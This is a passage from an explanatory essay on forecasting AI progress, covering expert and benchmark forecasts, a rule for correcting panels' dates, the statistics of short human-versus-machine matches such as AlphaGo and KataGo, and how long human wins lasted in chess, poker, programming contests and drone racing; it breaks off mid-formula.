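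A related milestone is harder to settle, because it requires AI to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals "routinely and autonomously" and also to choose the theorems. The 2016 panel expected this in 2066 and the 2022 panel in 2037. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published solutions to a large set of open problems, and some specialists were astonished. The mathematician Tim Santens, quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought one of the results "complete science fiction". The solutions come close to meeting the proof requirement, but people had posed the problems, so they do not show that AI can choose its own theorems.

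Much later forecasts had the same problem. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews a January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Within months the forecaster thought the prediction was clearly wrong, but then read it more closely and found that the wording left room for doubt about whether it was.

Nine other milestones, including assembling any Lego set and working out the physical laws of a virtual world, had a median date of 2026 in the original survey and were still open when Alexander graded them. Several have no agreed test, so a full scoring of the ten-year forecasts will depend heavily on who judges them.

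### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Benchmarks avoid most disputes about whether a forecast came true, and people now forecast them regularly. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects repeated forecasts from AI experts, the general public and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, joined the panel in August 2025. A year later, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he scored the forecasts of the previous 18 months, including his own.

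The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics and programming. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel, predicting that AI would solve 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd expected 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast, but the best system had already scored 53% by the end of 2025.

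Other forecasts were closer. Most panellists expected the 80% version of METR's time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, and it reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be slightly too optimistic.

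Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether that would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated every percentage point on a benchmark as the same amount of progress. He now thinks that at low scores, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one sooner than it seems.

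His results do not prove that forecasters are always too slow. All the forecasts cover the same 18 months, and a single unexpected acceleration would make most of them wrong in the same direction. A different group did well over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
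|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exact, and the others were too low by 12.6 and 20 points. Its forecasters had an advantage because OpenAI's o3 model had just raised the score from 2% to 24%, and they had to look only one year ahead.

Some forecasts have instead predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes an unusually rapid rise of AI and includes many numerical predictions with dates. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July 2026, with more data, they put it at about 75%. Kokotajlo helped write the scenario, but that gave him little reason to exaggerate how far off it was.

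Forecasts on open platforms also have a mixed record on AI. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the website Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The forecasts beat a simple statistical rule on both sets, but by a smaller margin on the AI questions (0.88 against 1.25 on the scale used). The AI questions may have been harder.

Readers can also mistake what a panel was forecasting. The LEAP researchers asked experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. An expert who thinks the rapid scenario has a 10% chance might still expect 23% of colleagues to choose it. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented the 23% as the probability of that scenario, and corrected its report after a critic pointed out the difference, according to a note to its *Introducing LEAP*.

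### A rule for correcting a panel's date

The record supports a modest correction based on how long similar forecasts took to come true:

1. Turn the panel's date into a wait, counted from the month in which the panel answered. If people answered in both framings, take the midpoint.
2. Collect past forecasts for the same kind of task by similar people. Divide each actual wait by the expected one. For an event that has not happened, record the ratio so far as "at least" that much.
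3. Find the median ratio, and move only halfway from 1 towards it. A handful of forecasts from the same few years is too little to justify the full correction.
4. Multiply the panel's wait by the result. Use the extreme ratios to set a range.

For tasks that a computer can score, the recent forecasts give these ratios, if the LEAP predictions date from the end of August 2025:

| Forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait | Ratio |
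|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath at 32% | 16 months | at most 4 | at most 0.25 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro at 23% | 16 months | at most 4 | at most 0.25 |
| 80% time horizon of three hours | 16 months | 8 | 0.5 |
| Combined revenue of $90 billion | 16 months | at most 11 | at most 0.7 |
| FrontierMath at 40% | 12 months | about 12 | 1 |

Revenue is not a task, but it helps check whether the same people underestimated the pace of AI progress in general. The median ratio is 0.5, and the midpoint between 1 and 0.5 is 0.75.

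Suppose that in December 2026 a panel forecasts when AI will beat the best human team at a new programming contest. The panel says four years when asked for the year with a 50% chance, but its answers imply eight years when it is asked for probabilities. Multiplying the midpoint, six years, by 0.75 gives 4.5 years, so the corrected date is mid-2031. For the early end of the range, the ratio of 0.25 gives 1.5 years, or mid-2028. For the late end, assume the panel is as over-optimistic as *AI 2027*. Its six years would then need to be divided by 0.75, which gives eight years, or December 2034. The forecast is then "about 2031, probably between 2028 and 2034".

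The right ratio of actual to forecast time depends on the kind of task. In 2016, experts put success at StarCraft II about five years away, and more than ten years have passed without a known success, so the ratio for that game is at least 2. A panel's date for a robot sport, or for a game that no laboratory is working on, should not be moved earlier because of results in mathematics and programming.

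The rule would have failed on the unsolved mathematics problem. Multiplying the forecast wait of 27 years by 0.75 gives about 20 years, and even the lowest ratio in the table gives almost seven. The true wait was three years. Correcting a panel's date works best when the panel expects an event within a few years. When experts say "decades", a forecaster should give that estimate little weight, look for a measured trend instead, and keep a non-negligible probability that the event will happen in the next few years.

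## Reading the result of a match

Most matches between a person and a machine last three to five games, so the score gives a forecaster only a rough estimate of how strong each side is.

AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in March 2016 is the best-known example. In *8 years later*, Lee recalls expecting an easy victory. Instead, AlphaGo won four of the five games, losing only the fourth.

### What four wins in five can show

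The obvious estimate of AlphaGo's chance of winning a game is 4/5, or 80%. On the Elo scale this is a lead of about 240 points. To see how uncertain that is, a forecaster can work out a *95% confidence interval*, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value at least 95% of the time. For a 4–1 score, the two ends come from two questions:

1. How weak could AlphaGo be and still have a 2.5% chance of winning at least four games out of five? If p is its chance per game, then 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.025, which gives p = 0.28.
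2. How strong could it be and still have a 2.5% chance of losing at least one? Here 1 − p⁵ = 0.025, which gives p = 0.995.

On the Elo scale, a win probability of p corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) points, so the interval runs from about −160 to +920. The score alone is consistent with AlphaGo being a clear underdog that got lucky, or being so strong that Lee would win one game in 200.

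| Score | Estimated chance per game | 95% interval | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–1 | 67% | 9% to 99% | −390 to +830 |
| 4–1 | 80% | 28% to 99.5% | −160 to +920 |
| 5–0 | 100% | 48% to 100% | −15 or more |
| 16–4 | 80% | 56% to 94% | +45 to +490 |
| 80–20 | 80% | 71% to 87% | +155 to +335 |

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0, and AlphaStar beat TLO and MaNa by the same score. By this standard, five straight wins are not quite enough to rule out an even match, but six would be.

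The stronger side also loses short matches fairly often. Suppose a machine wins 75% of its games against a champion. If they play all five games of a best-of-five match, the champion has an 8.8% chance of winning exactly three, a 1.5% chance of winning four and a 0.1% chance of winning all five. The machine therefore loses the match about one time in ten, and such a loss can make a correct forecast that the machine is stronger look wrong.

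A short match is better at showing which side is stronger than by how much. A 4–1 win is 27 times as likely for a program that wins 75% of its games as for one that wins 25%. But it is only 2.5 times as likely for the 75% program as for one that is exactly level with its opponent. Someone who knew nothing beforehand, and thought every chance from 0 to 100% equally plausible, should have come away 89% sure that AlphaGo was the favourite. For a sixth game on the same terms, that person should have given AlphaGo a 71% chance, by a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised:

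chance of winning the next game = (wins + 1) / (games + 2)

This is lower than 80% because five games are not enough to take the raw score at face value.

### Game four and the evidence that followed

Lee had already lost the match and was behind in the fourth game on 13 March when he played move 78, a wedge between two of AlphaGo's stones in the middle of the board. 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) describes the move as outside AlphaGo's calculations. The program made a series of elementary mistakes and eventually resigned. Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, said at the time that AlphaGo went wrong on its next move. AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances stayed at about 70% until around move 87, then fell sharply.

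There are two ways to read that loss. AlphaGo may have been a program that would lose one game in five to a player like Lee, in no particular pattern. Or it may have been nearly unbeatable except in a kind of position that it misjudged, which Lee happened to reach once. These two programs would perform very differently against an opponent who had time to study them, but one loss isn't enough to tell which of them AlphaGo was. Hassabis told reporters that the defeat would help his team find weaknesses to work on, according to Fortune (2016).

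Later results showed that machines had overtaken the best Go players. Around the start of 2017, an improved AlphaGo playing online under the name Master won 60 fast games in a row against professionals. The 95% confidence interval for its win rate in those games starts at 94%, which corresponds to a lead of about 480 Elo points. AlphaGo then beat Ke Jie 3–0 in May 2017. Other laboratories soon had similar results. *Spatial Average Pooling for Computer Go* reports that Facebook's ELF program, running on a single graphics chip, beat top Korean professionals 14–0.

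None of these games involved the program that Lee played. After his second loss, Ke said that AlphaGo had seemed close to human the year before but now played like "the God of Go" (Fortune, 2017). The later games are excellent evidence of AlphaGo's strength in 2017 but weaker evidence of its strength in March 2016. A question about whether any machine had overtaken professionals could safely close in 2017, though it remains uncertain how strong the 2016 version was.

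### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 a publisher of mathematics textbooks and the Korea Economic Daily staged a three-game match in Seoul between KataGo and Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. Shin received a two-stone handicap because the program was stronger, according to 정's *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간* (2026), and he spent more than a month preparing. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that the two stones put him 18.5 points ahead at the start, with a calculated winning chance of 99%.

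The 99% is misleading because figures of this kind estimate the chance of winning if both sides play about as well as the program from then on. Professionals who take a two-stone handicap against a top program usually lose. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, told the game designer Frank Lantz that the Chinese program FineArt wins about 90% of its two-stone games against professionals online. Shin had never won with two stones in practice and needed three to have a chance. Before the match, people in the Go world thought winning one game would be a success.

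Shin had five hours for each game, and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had at most 20 seconds a move and could not calculate while Shin was thinking. It ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards, which a wealthy enthusiast could own. This hardware can examine tens of thousands of positions in 20 seconds, and KataGo is already much stronger than the best people when it examines only 4,096 a move. The time limits probably helped Shin more by giving him hours to think than by weakening the program.

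| Game | Result | Points Shin gave up from his 18.5-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo won; Shin resigned | more than 18.5 |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 14 |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 7 |

KataGo's second stone in the first game, the third move overall, was so unusual that Shin felt all his preparation had been wasted. He played cautiously, made a mistake at move 90, and then had to attack a group of white stones that KataGo easily saved.

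Shin changed his approach for the second game. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) describes how he chose the "flying knife", a very long standard opening that fills most of a corner. He had memorised the best replies, many of them from KataGo, so he could use up part of the board without losing much of his lead there. He won after nearly five hours. In the third game he avoided close fighting almost entirely and won comfortably.

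### How much the 2–1 score changes

Three games leave a wide interval, from 9% to 99%, but the forecaster also knows how other professionals have done with two stones. If Shin had only their 10% chance in each game, he would win at least two games out of three about 3% of the time, or about 6% of the time with a 15% chance. Luck is therefore a possible but poor explanation, and Shin's real chance under these conditions was probably well above 10%.

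Different playing conditions may account for much of this. The FineArt games are casual, with a minute for each move, whereas Shin had five hours, a month of preparation and a large prize to play for. He is also further ahead of other professionals than any champion in recent memory.

KataGo's settings matter too. *KataGo new run*, by its developer, lightvector, describes training games in which one side could search much more than the other but started at a disadvantage. The network learned that the side with more search should play aggressively. Users can turn on this style when KataGo gives a handicap, to make it seek complications that a weaker player will get wrong. Morse understood that the organisers had turned such features down for the match, but he could not explain the strange opening move in the first game, which looked typical of the handicap style and would be extremely rare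 without it.

Laplace's rule gives Shin a 60% chance of winning another game on the same terms. A forecaster who treats the FineArt record as equivalent to ten earlier games with one win would count three wins in 13 games and estimate 23%. The right figure depends on how comparable those earlier games are. They differed in time, preparation and probably settings, so a figure between the two is reasonable.

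The winning margins contain more information than the score, but they are easy to over-read. Shin gave up only seven points in the third game, slightly less than the *komi* of about 7.5 points that White normally receives for moving second. Morse raised the idea that Shin could therefore nearly hold his own in an even game with no komi, but did not believe it. Shin gave up some points on purpose to keep the position simple, which a player without a lead cannot safely do. Live in the Future's *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* quotes Shin as saying that beating AI on even terms is currently impossible.

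### When the handicap drops out of the story

Korean and Chinese reports in July generally made the terms of the match clear. In *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, 천 (2026) called Shin the first player to beat KataGo in an official game, but noted that he had received a two-stone handicap.

By September, the handicap was easier to miss in coverage of the match. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, published on the 5th, does not mention it in the headline or the opening. The opening also says that Shin had become the first human to defeat KataGo, which is untrue without further qualification. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI* had already reported that the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the program, using a weakness that researchers had found. Go Magic's course *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), published the same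 month, explains both the two stones and the time advantage, and adds that the organisers meant them to give the sides roughly equal chances.

A reader who knew the earlier evidence could have guessed that the headline left something out. If KataGo wins 99% of even games against Shin, he would win a three-game match about once in 3,400 attempts. It is far more likely that he had an advantage the headline didn't mention. When a result contradicts many earlier ones, the first thing to check is whether the two sides played on equal terms.

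### Measuring a gap that is too wide for even games

Handicaps are still very useful, because games without a handicap stop being informative once one side wins nearly all of them. A lead of 800 Elo points gives an expected score of 99%, and a lead of 1,200 gives 99.9%. With either lead, the weaker side would probably win at most one of a hundred games without draws.

The information each game gives about the rating gap is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that one side wins. This is 0.25 for an even contest and 0.0099 when the favourite has a 99% chance, so one even game gives about as much information as 25 lopsided ones. A handicap makes the games close again, and the handicap at which each side wins half the time measures the gap.

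Organisers can look for that point by starting with a plausible handicap, reducing it whenever the person wins and increasing it whenever the machine wins. After a few dozen games, the handicap should hover around the level where the chances are equal. In Go, whole stones are a coarse unit, since Morse puts a full stone at about 14 points, but organisers can make finer adjustments by adding or subtracting points of komi.

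A handicap scale can also measure the gap between machines and people both before and after the machines overtake them. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* notes that earlier programs had beaten professionals of the highest rank, 9 dan, only with a handicap of four or five stones. Now the top professional receives two stones from the machine. That is a shift of about six stones since the years just before AlphaGo, although the players and conditions were different.

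Extending that trend far into the future would be a mistake. Morse believes that KataGo is within one stone of perfect play, because strong programs can barely beat each other and most of their errors lose only a fraction of a point. If that is right, even a flawless program could give Shin only about one more handicap stone than KataGo can.

### Chess without a piece

In chess the stronger side can give a handicap by starting without a pawn or a piece. For a long time, it seemed that no engine could start without a knight and still beat a grandmaster. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo 5–1 when it played without a knight, though Komodo would have easily beaten him in even games.

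Ordinary chess engines are bad at playing a knight down because they choose moves assuming the opponent will find the best reply. A grandmaster who is a knight ahead can win easily by trading pieces and keeping the extra one. The engine may allow those trades because, in a lost position, it rates all its options as about equally hopeless.

Developers have since trained versions of the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero specifically to play with a piece missing. These versions keep the position complicated and set traps that can be refuted only with several precise moves. Chess players now report that the version without a knight easily beats grandmasters. Others start without a rook or even the queen, and anyone can play them free on the website Lichess, where strong players recommend them for opponents of master strength and above. But games there are mostly fast, and people make far more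 mistakes in fast games, so a grandmaster with several hours to play might still do as well as Smerdon did.

The handicap that a chess engine can give has therefore grown a great deal for reasons that have little to do with its strength in even games. It depends partly on how well the engine exploits people's mistakes. In the Go match, if KataGo really played without its handicap style, two stones may understate the handicap it could give Shin, just as Smerdon's score understated what a chess engine could do without a knight. Shin's sponsors plan another match next year, possibly with the handicap style on and with KataGo allowed to think during his turns.

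### Conditions that change what a score means

**Access to earlier games.** Lee had little to study, because AlphaGo's only published games against a professional were an older version's games against Fan Hui. Shin could run KataGo on his own computer every day. A win over an unprepared champion shows only that the machine is stronger at first meeting, since the champion might do better after looking for its weaknesses.

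**Changes between games.** The intervals above assume that each side's chance of winning a game stays the same throughout the match. But IBM's team could adjust Deep Blue between its games against Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind used a different version of AlphaStar in every game. Human players change too. If Shin had a 10% chance of winning the first game and a 60% chance once he had found a better plan, his score reflects an average of the two, but the 60% is the better forecast for his next game.

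**Fatigue and nerves.** Machines do not tire, but Ke was tugging his hair and laying his head on the table by the end of his second game against AlphaGo. Shin said after his first loss that a single surprising move had upset his state of mind. More games narrow the interval but also tire the person, so a long match may underrate someone who would do well when fresh. Spreading the games over several weeks, or over several people of similar strength, partly avoids this problem.

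**The choice of opponent.** Fan Hui was a 2-dan professional and Lee a 9-dan, so AlphaGo's 5–0 win over Fan left many experts unconvinced. Games against several strong players are better evidence than the same number against one, whose style may happen to suit the program. Aju News reported, for example, that in January 2019 Shin became the fifth professional to lose to the Korean program HanDol in one series.

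A laboratory that plays in private can wait for a good score before publishing. An evenly matched program wins at least four games out of five about 19% of the time. If its makers play four private matches and announce only the best, they have a 56% chance of being able to report 4–1 or 5–0. Even an honest laboratory has to decide which games count. DeepMind disclosed that Fan Hui had also won two of five informal, faster games against AlphaGo, but people remember the 5–0 score from the formal games. Counting all ten games gives 8–2, with an interval of 44% to 97% for AlphaGo's win rate.

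Organisers can prevent this by announcing the number of games, the program's version and the rules before play begins, and then publishing every game. Lee and Shin both played their matches in public, so nobody could have hidden a different result.

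## Judging how long a human win will last

A person's win over a strong machine is evidence about one version of that machine. Its makers usually build another version, so a forecaster also has to estimate how long the win will last.

### Three famous rematches

In August 1992 Marion Tinsley kept his draughts title against Chinook with four wins, two losses and 33 draws. He scored 20.5 points out of 39, which corresponds to an Elo lead of only 18 points. He was ill when he resigned the return match two years later, so the date of Chinook's success depended on his health as well as on the program's improvement.

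A machine can reverse a narrow defeat before it becomes the stronger player. Garry Kasparov lost the first game of his February 1996 match against Deep Blue but won the match 4–2, a score equivalent to a lead of 120 Elo points. IBM then doubled the machine's speed. Its makers expected 200 points from every tenfold increase in speed, so the doubling was worth about 60 points, or roughly 15 months of ordinary progress in chess programs. Kasparov should still have been about 60 points ahead in the May 1997 rematch, with an expected score of 0.59 per game. If just under half of the games were draws, a machine that far behind would win a six-game match about one time in five. Deep Blue won 3.5–2.5, so either it was lucky or IBM's other changes, such as those to its evaluation, mattered more than the hardware.

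Machines took longer to reverse a human win in poker. In spring 2015, four professionals played two-player no-limit hold'em against Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University. They won 732,713 chips over 80,000 hands, or about nine chips a hand, with the larger forced bet set at 100. Claudico's developers called this a statistical tie because luck plays such a large part in poker. In January 2017, the university's next program, Libratus, won 1,766,250 chips from four professionals over 120,000 hands, or about 15 a hand. Two of the four had also played Claudico. Each night, Libratus computed better responses to the bet sizes its opponents had used that day, so they had little time to exploit any gap they found.

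| Person's win | Machine's return | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Tinsley beat Chinook, August 1992 | Tinsley resigned the title, August 1994 | 24 months |
| Kasparov beat Deep Blue, February 1996 | Deep Blue won the rematch, May 1997 | 15 months |
| Professionals beat Claudico, May 2015 | Libratus beat professionals, January 2017 | 20 months |

These gaps run from one match to the next, and organisers choose when matches take place. A machine may therefore have been good enough to win some months before it played.

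### AtCoder, 2025 and 2026

AtCoder, a Japanese website that runs programming contests, invites about a dozen of the world's best competitors to its World Tour Finals each year. The finals have two divisions. In the *heuristic* division, contestants work on a single problem that is too hard to solve perfectly, and the best approximate solution wins. In the *algorithm* division, they write programs that must give exact answers to several mathematical problems.

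OpenAI sponsored the 2025 heuristic final and entered its own model. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic*, contestants had ten hours and could submit as often as every five minutes. heise's *AI loses in coding duel* reports that everyone used identical hardware and that OpenAI's model was comparable to o3.

The model led for most of the day before Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer and former OpenAI employee who competes as Psyho, overtook it. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* gives the final scores as 1,812,272,558,909 for Dębiak and 1,654,675,725,406 for the model, a margin of 9.5%. Dębiak said he was "barely alive" by the end and wrote that humanity had prevailed "for now".

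The 9.5% is hard to interpret, because the same difference in skill could have produced a gap of 1% or 50% with a different problem or scoring rule. The ranking was more informative, because the model finished second in a field of the world's best.

Results from ordinary AtCoder contests were a further warning. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that the Tokyo company's program, ALE-Agent, came 21st in a field of 1,000 people in May 2025. On 14 December it won a four-hour contest against 804 people. According to Sakana AI, it made nearly 4,800 calls to models from OpenAI and Google, which cost about $1,300 in total. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem and is one of the top players, had expected it to be hard for language models and was stunned.

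That win did not show that machines had overtaken the best people at heuristic contests. ALE-Agent had never won before, and its rating across all its contests would have ranked 66th among active users. A four-hour contest also favours a program that can try thousands of ideas quickly.

The 2026 finals gave people more time. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* describes a two-day contest with no submissions between 10 pm and 8 am, and a 600,000 yen bonus for anyone who beat the AI and came first. The organisers also picked a problem meant to suit people, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), but OpenAI's system still won. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed that this was hard to estimate.

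The algorithm final followed the next day. A year earlier, OpenAI's models had not been good enough to enter that division. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* lists five problems, A to E, worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points. OpenAI's system solved all five, for the full 8,300 points. The best human score was 4,300. None of the 12 finalists solved C or E, so the top human must have solved A, B and D.

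The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that the system solved problems A, B and C quickly but needed about three hours for D and longer for E. No human finalist solved C, while at least one person solved a problem that took the system hours. The problems that were hard for people still differed from those that were hard for the machine, but the machine no longer had a weakness large enough to make it lose the contest.

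Borys Minaiev, a former world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that six months earlier the company's system could not have solved most of these problems. Dębiak's win had lasted 12 months, the shortest time possible in an annual contest.

### The student contests

The AtCoder result fits a steep rise in machine performance at two student contests. School students compete alone in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), and university students compete in teams in the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC).

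| Contest | Machine's result | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| IOI 2024 | OpenAI's system just missed a bronze medal | 49th percentile |
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI's system earned a gold-level score | Behind five of 330 contestants |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems | Would have come first |
| IOI 2026 | A system built on Nvidia's Nemotron scored 535.4 out of 600 | Best human score 498.27 |

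The first three rows come from The Decoder. At the ICPC, GPT-5 solved 11 of the problems. An experimental model took nine submissions to solve the last one, which no human team had solved.

The IOI 2026 result comes from *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026). The system generates many solutions, tests them and revises the promising ones. Its developers had worked out their methods on the 2025 problems, where one version scored 502, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3. A score on problems that guided the design is weak evidence of how a system will do on new ones, so they ran the 2026 system during the contest, with the same limits on time, submissions and internet access as the students.

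In two years machines went from the middle of the field to the top. Within weeks of Dębiak's win in July 2025, the IOI results showed that a machine had passed almost half the field in one year. Those results were a reason to doubt that the best programmers had a secure lead, as his win alone might have suggested. The contests differ, but the same general models competed in both, so progress in one was evidence about the other.

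### Arimaa

Some human wins last longer. After Kasparov's defeat, the computer engineer Omar Syed designed the board game Arimaa to be playable with a chess set but hard for computers. He published the rules in 2002 and offered $10,000 for a program that could run on ordinary hardware and beat three top players in a series of games.

The rules make the search methods that had worked in chess less effective. A player may make up to four steps in a turn and divide them among several pieces, so a typical position allows about 17,000 different turns, compared with about 35 moves in chess. Both sides also choose how to arrange their pieces at the start, so a program cannot rely on memorised openings.

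People won every Arimaa Challenge from 2004 to 2014. In April 2015 David Wu's program Sharp won seven of its nine games and took the prize.

Humans stayed ahead of programs at Arimaa for more than 12 years, but the game's design may explain only part of that. Few people played it, a small group of hobbyists wrote the programs, and the $10,000 prize was far less than IBM spent on chess. Nobody knows how long humans would have stayed ahead if a large laboratory had worked on the game.

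### Drone racing

People and machines have taken turns winning drone races since 2022. Pilots wear goggles that show the view from a camera on the drone, and steer it through a series of gates at speeds that can reach 100 km/h or more.

Autonomous drones started far behind human pilots. In December 2019 the best of nine autonomous drones finished a course in Texas in 12 seconds, Fortune (2019) reported. The professional pilot Gabriel Kocher took six seconds, according to *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023).

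The University of Zurich's drone Swift raced three champions in 2022. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports that it won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human. With so few races, the 95% confidence interval for its chance of winning runs from 39% to 79%. Swift lost four races by hitting a gate, four by colliding with its opponent and only two by being slower. Excluding the eight races it lost to crashes, it won 15 of 17.

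Swift raced with only its own sensors, but its makers had used motion-capture cameras around the track to tune it beforehand. In April 2025, the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) allowed no tracking equipment at any stage and supplied the drones, each with a single forward-facing camera. Delta's *AI Drone from TU Delft outpaces human pilots at World Championship* and Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues' *MonoRace* (2026) report that a drone from MAVLab, a laboratory at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), beat 13 other AI teams and then three human champions.

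MAVLab's drone finished its first two duels in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while the fastest time listed for a person in the tournament was 19.14 seconds. These times are good evidence that the drone was faster. The final adds little to that evidence because the results list no finishing time for either side, although ESA (2025) quotes a team member as saying that the drone crossed the line first.

Nine months later, on 21 and 22 January 2026, Minchan Kim, a world champion from South Korea, beat a drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII) by five heats to four, according to A2RL. The drone hit a gate in the last heat.

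Forecasters should arrange results by the date of the match, because scientific papers often appear a year or more after the events they describe. MAVLab won its race in April 2025, before Kim's win, but *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) covered the victory in October 2026, when a journal published the research, and dated the race to November 2025. Anyone following the news could easily get the order of the two wins wrong.

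### Fastest lap, duel and crowded race

Part of the disagreement comes from treating three different contests as one.

To set the fastest lap, a drone has to fly well once, alone, and a crash costs it only that attempt. In a duel, it must be fast and also finish, at the first try and with another drone nearby. In a crowded race, it must also avoid several moving opponents. The main results of the two A2RL seasons show how little success in one contest guarantees success in another:

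| Contest | April 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest autonomous drone | MAVLab | TII |
| Duel with people | MAVLab beat three champions | Kim beat TII 5–4 |
| Several autonomous drones at once | TII | MAVLab |

In both seasons, the team with the fastest drone lost the main multi-drone race. The organisers' announcement on Business Wire lists the 2025 winners.

Bahnam and colleagues' figures show how much the format matters. The control program that won the 2025 time trial completed five of its seven flights. Suppose that it always beats a person when it finishes, that the person always finishes, and that its chance of finishing is 5/7:

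- In a time trial with five attempts, the chance of completing at least one is 1 − (2/7)⁵, or 99.8%.
- In a single duel, its chance of winning is 5/7, or 71%.
- In three duels in a row, as in the knockout, its chance of winning all of them is (5/7)³, or 36%.

So a drone can be much faster than any person and still be unlikely to win a knockout tournament. Real opponents also crash, which improves the drone's chances.

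Speed can even hurt a drone's result when it races against several others. MAVLab's drone took off first in the 2025 four-drone race and was soon lapping the others, but it could not detect them, flew into one and came third. Dajani (2026) reports in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* that only one of four drones completed a similar race in January 2026.

Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain why drone programs trained alone do so badly when racing each other. Each learns the same ideal line through the gates, so four copies head for the same point. In simulation they collided at the first gate 85% of the time. Training the drones against many different opponents instead, including older versions of themselves, halved collisions and slowed the average lap by only 0.03 seconds.

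The trained drones then raced Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion whom Swift had also faced. In five duels the drone finished every time, while Schaepper completed 53% of the distance on average. In four races against three drones at once, he averaged 58% and the drones 92%. He finished ahead of any drone only once, when two of them collided and he came second. He was usually behind and took growing risks to catch up.

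Those drones received everyone's exact position from motion-capture cameras, which A2RL forbids. The experiment suggests that machines can already handle the tactics of a crowded race, but it doesn't show that they can see well enough to race in one without those cameras.

### What Kim's win rested on

Kim took the opposite approach to Schaepper. According to Dajani, he often let the drone take an early lead, flew clean laps and waited for it to crash. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the TII team, said the difference was that Kim, unlike the drone, could keep flying after a crash. Unfamiliar lighting and turbulence from another drone nearby could also upset the drone's sensors.

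Kim had also beaten an earlier TII drone. *On Your Own* (Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in the motion-capture arena where the team had developed its software and in a hangar without that equipment. In the arena, the drone averaged 4.65 seconds a lap using its own sensors and Kim averaged 4.71, but Kim's best lap was 3.84 seconds, more than half a second faster than the drone's. In the hangar, Kim was also faster on average, at 5.80 seconds to the drone's 6.02.

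In the hangar, the drone's lap times were far more consistent than Kim's, with a standard deviation of 0.06 seconds compared with 0.40. But the drone coped less well when something went wrong. It crashed four times, three of them in collisions with Kim, who recovered from two of those collisions.

Kim is also unusually good. The other two professionals in the arena averaged 6.51 and 7.71 seconds a lap, roughly 40% and 60% longer than he did. At public events in 2024, TII's drone beat the faster of the two in both time trials and duels. Machines had therefore overtaken some professional pilots well before January 2026, and Kim's win is poor evidence that other pilots could have done the same.

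### When a narrow win disappears

If a person's win reflects a lead in general skill, and machines improve at a steady rate, the lead should last for about

time = person's lead / machine's gain per year

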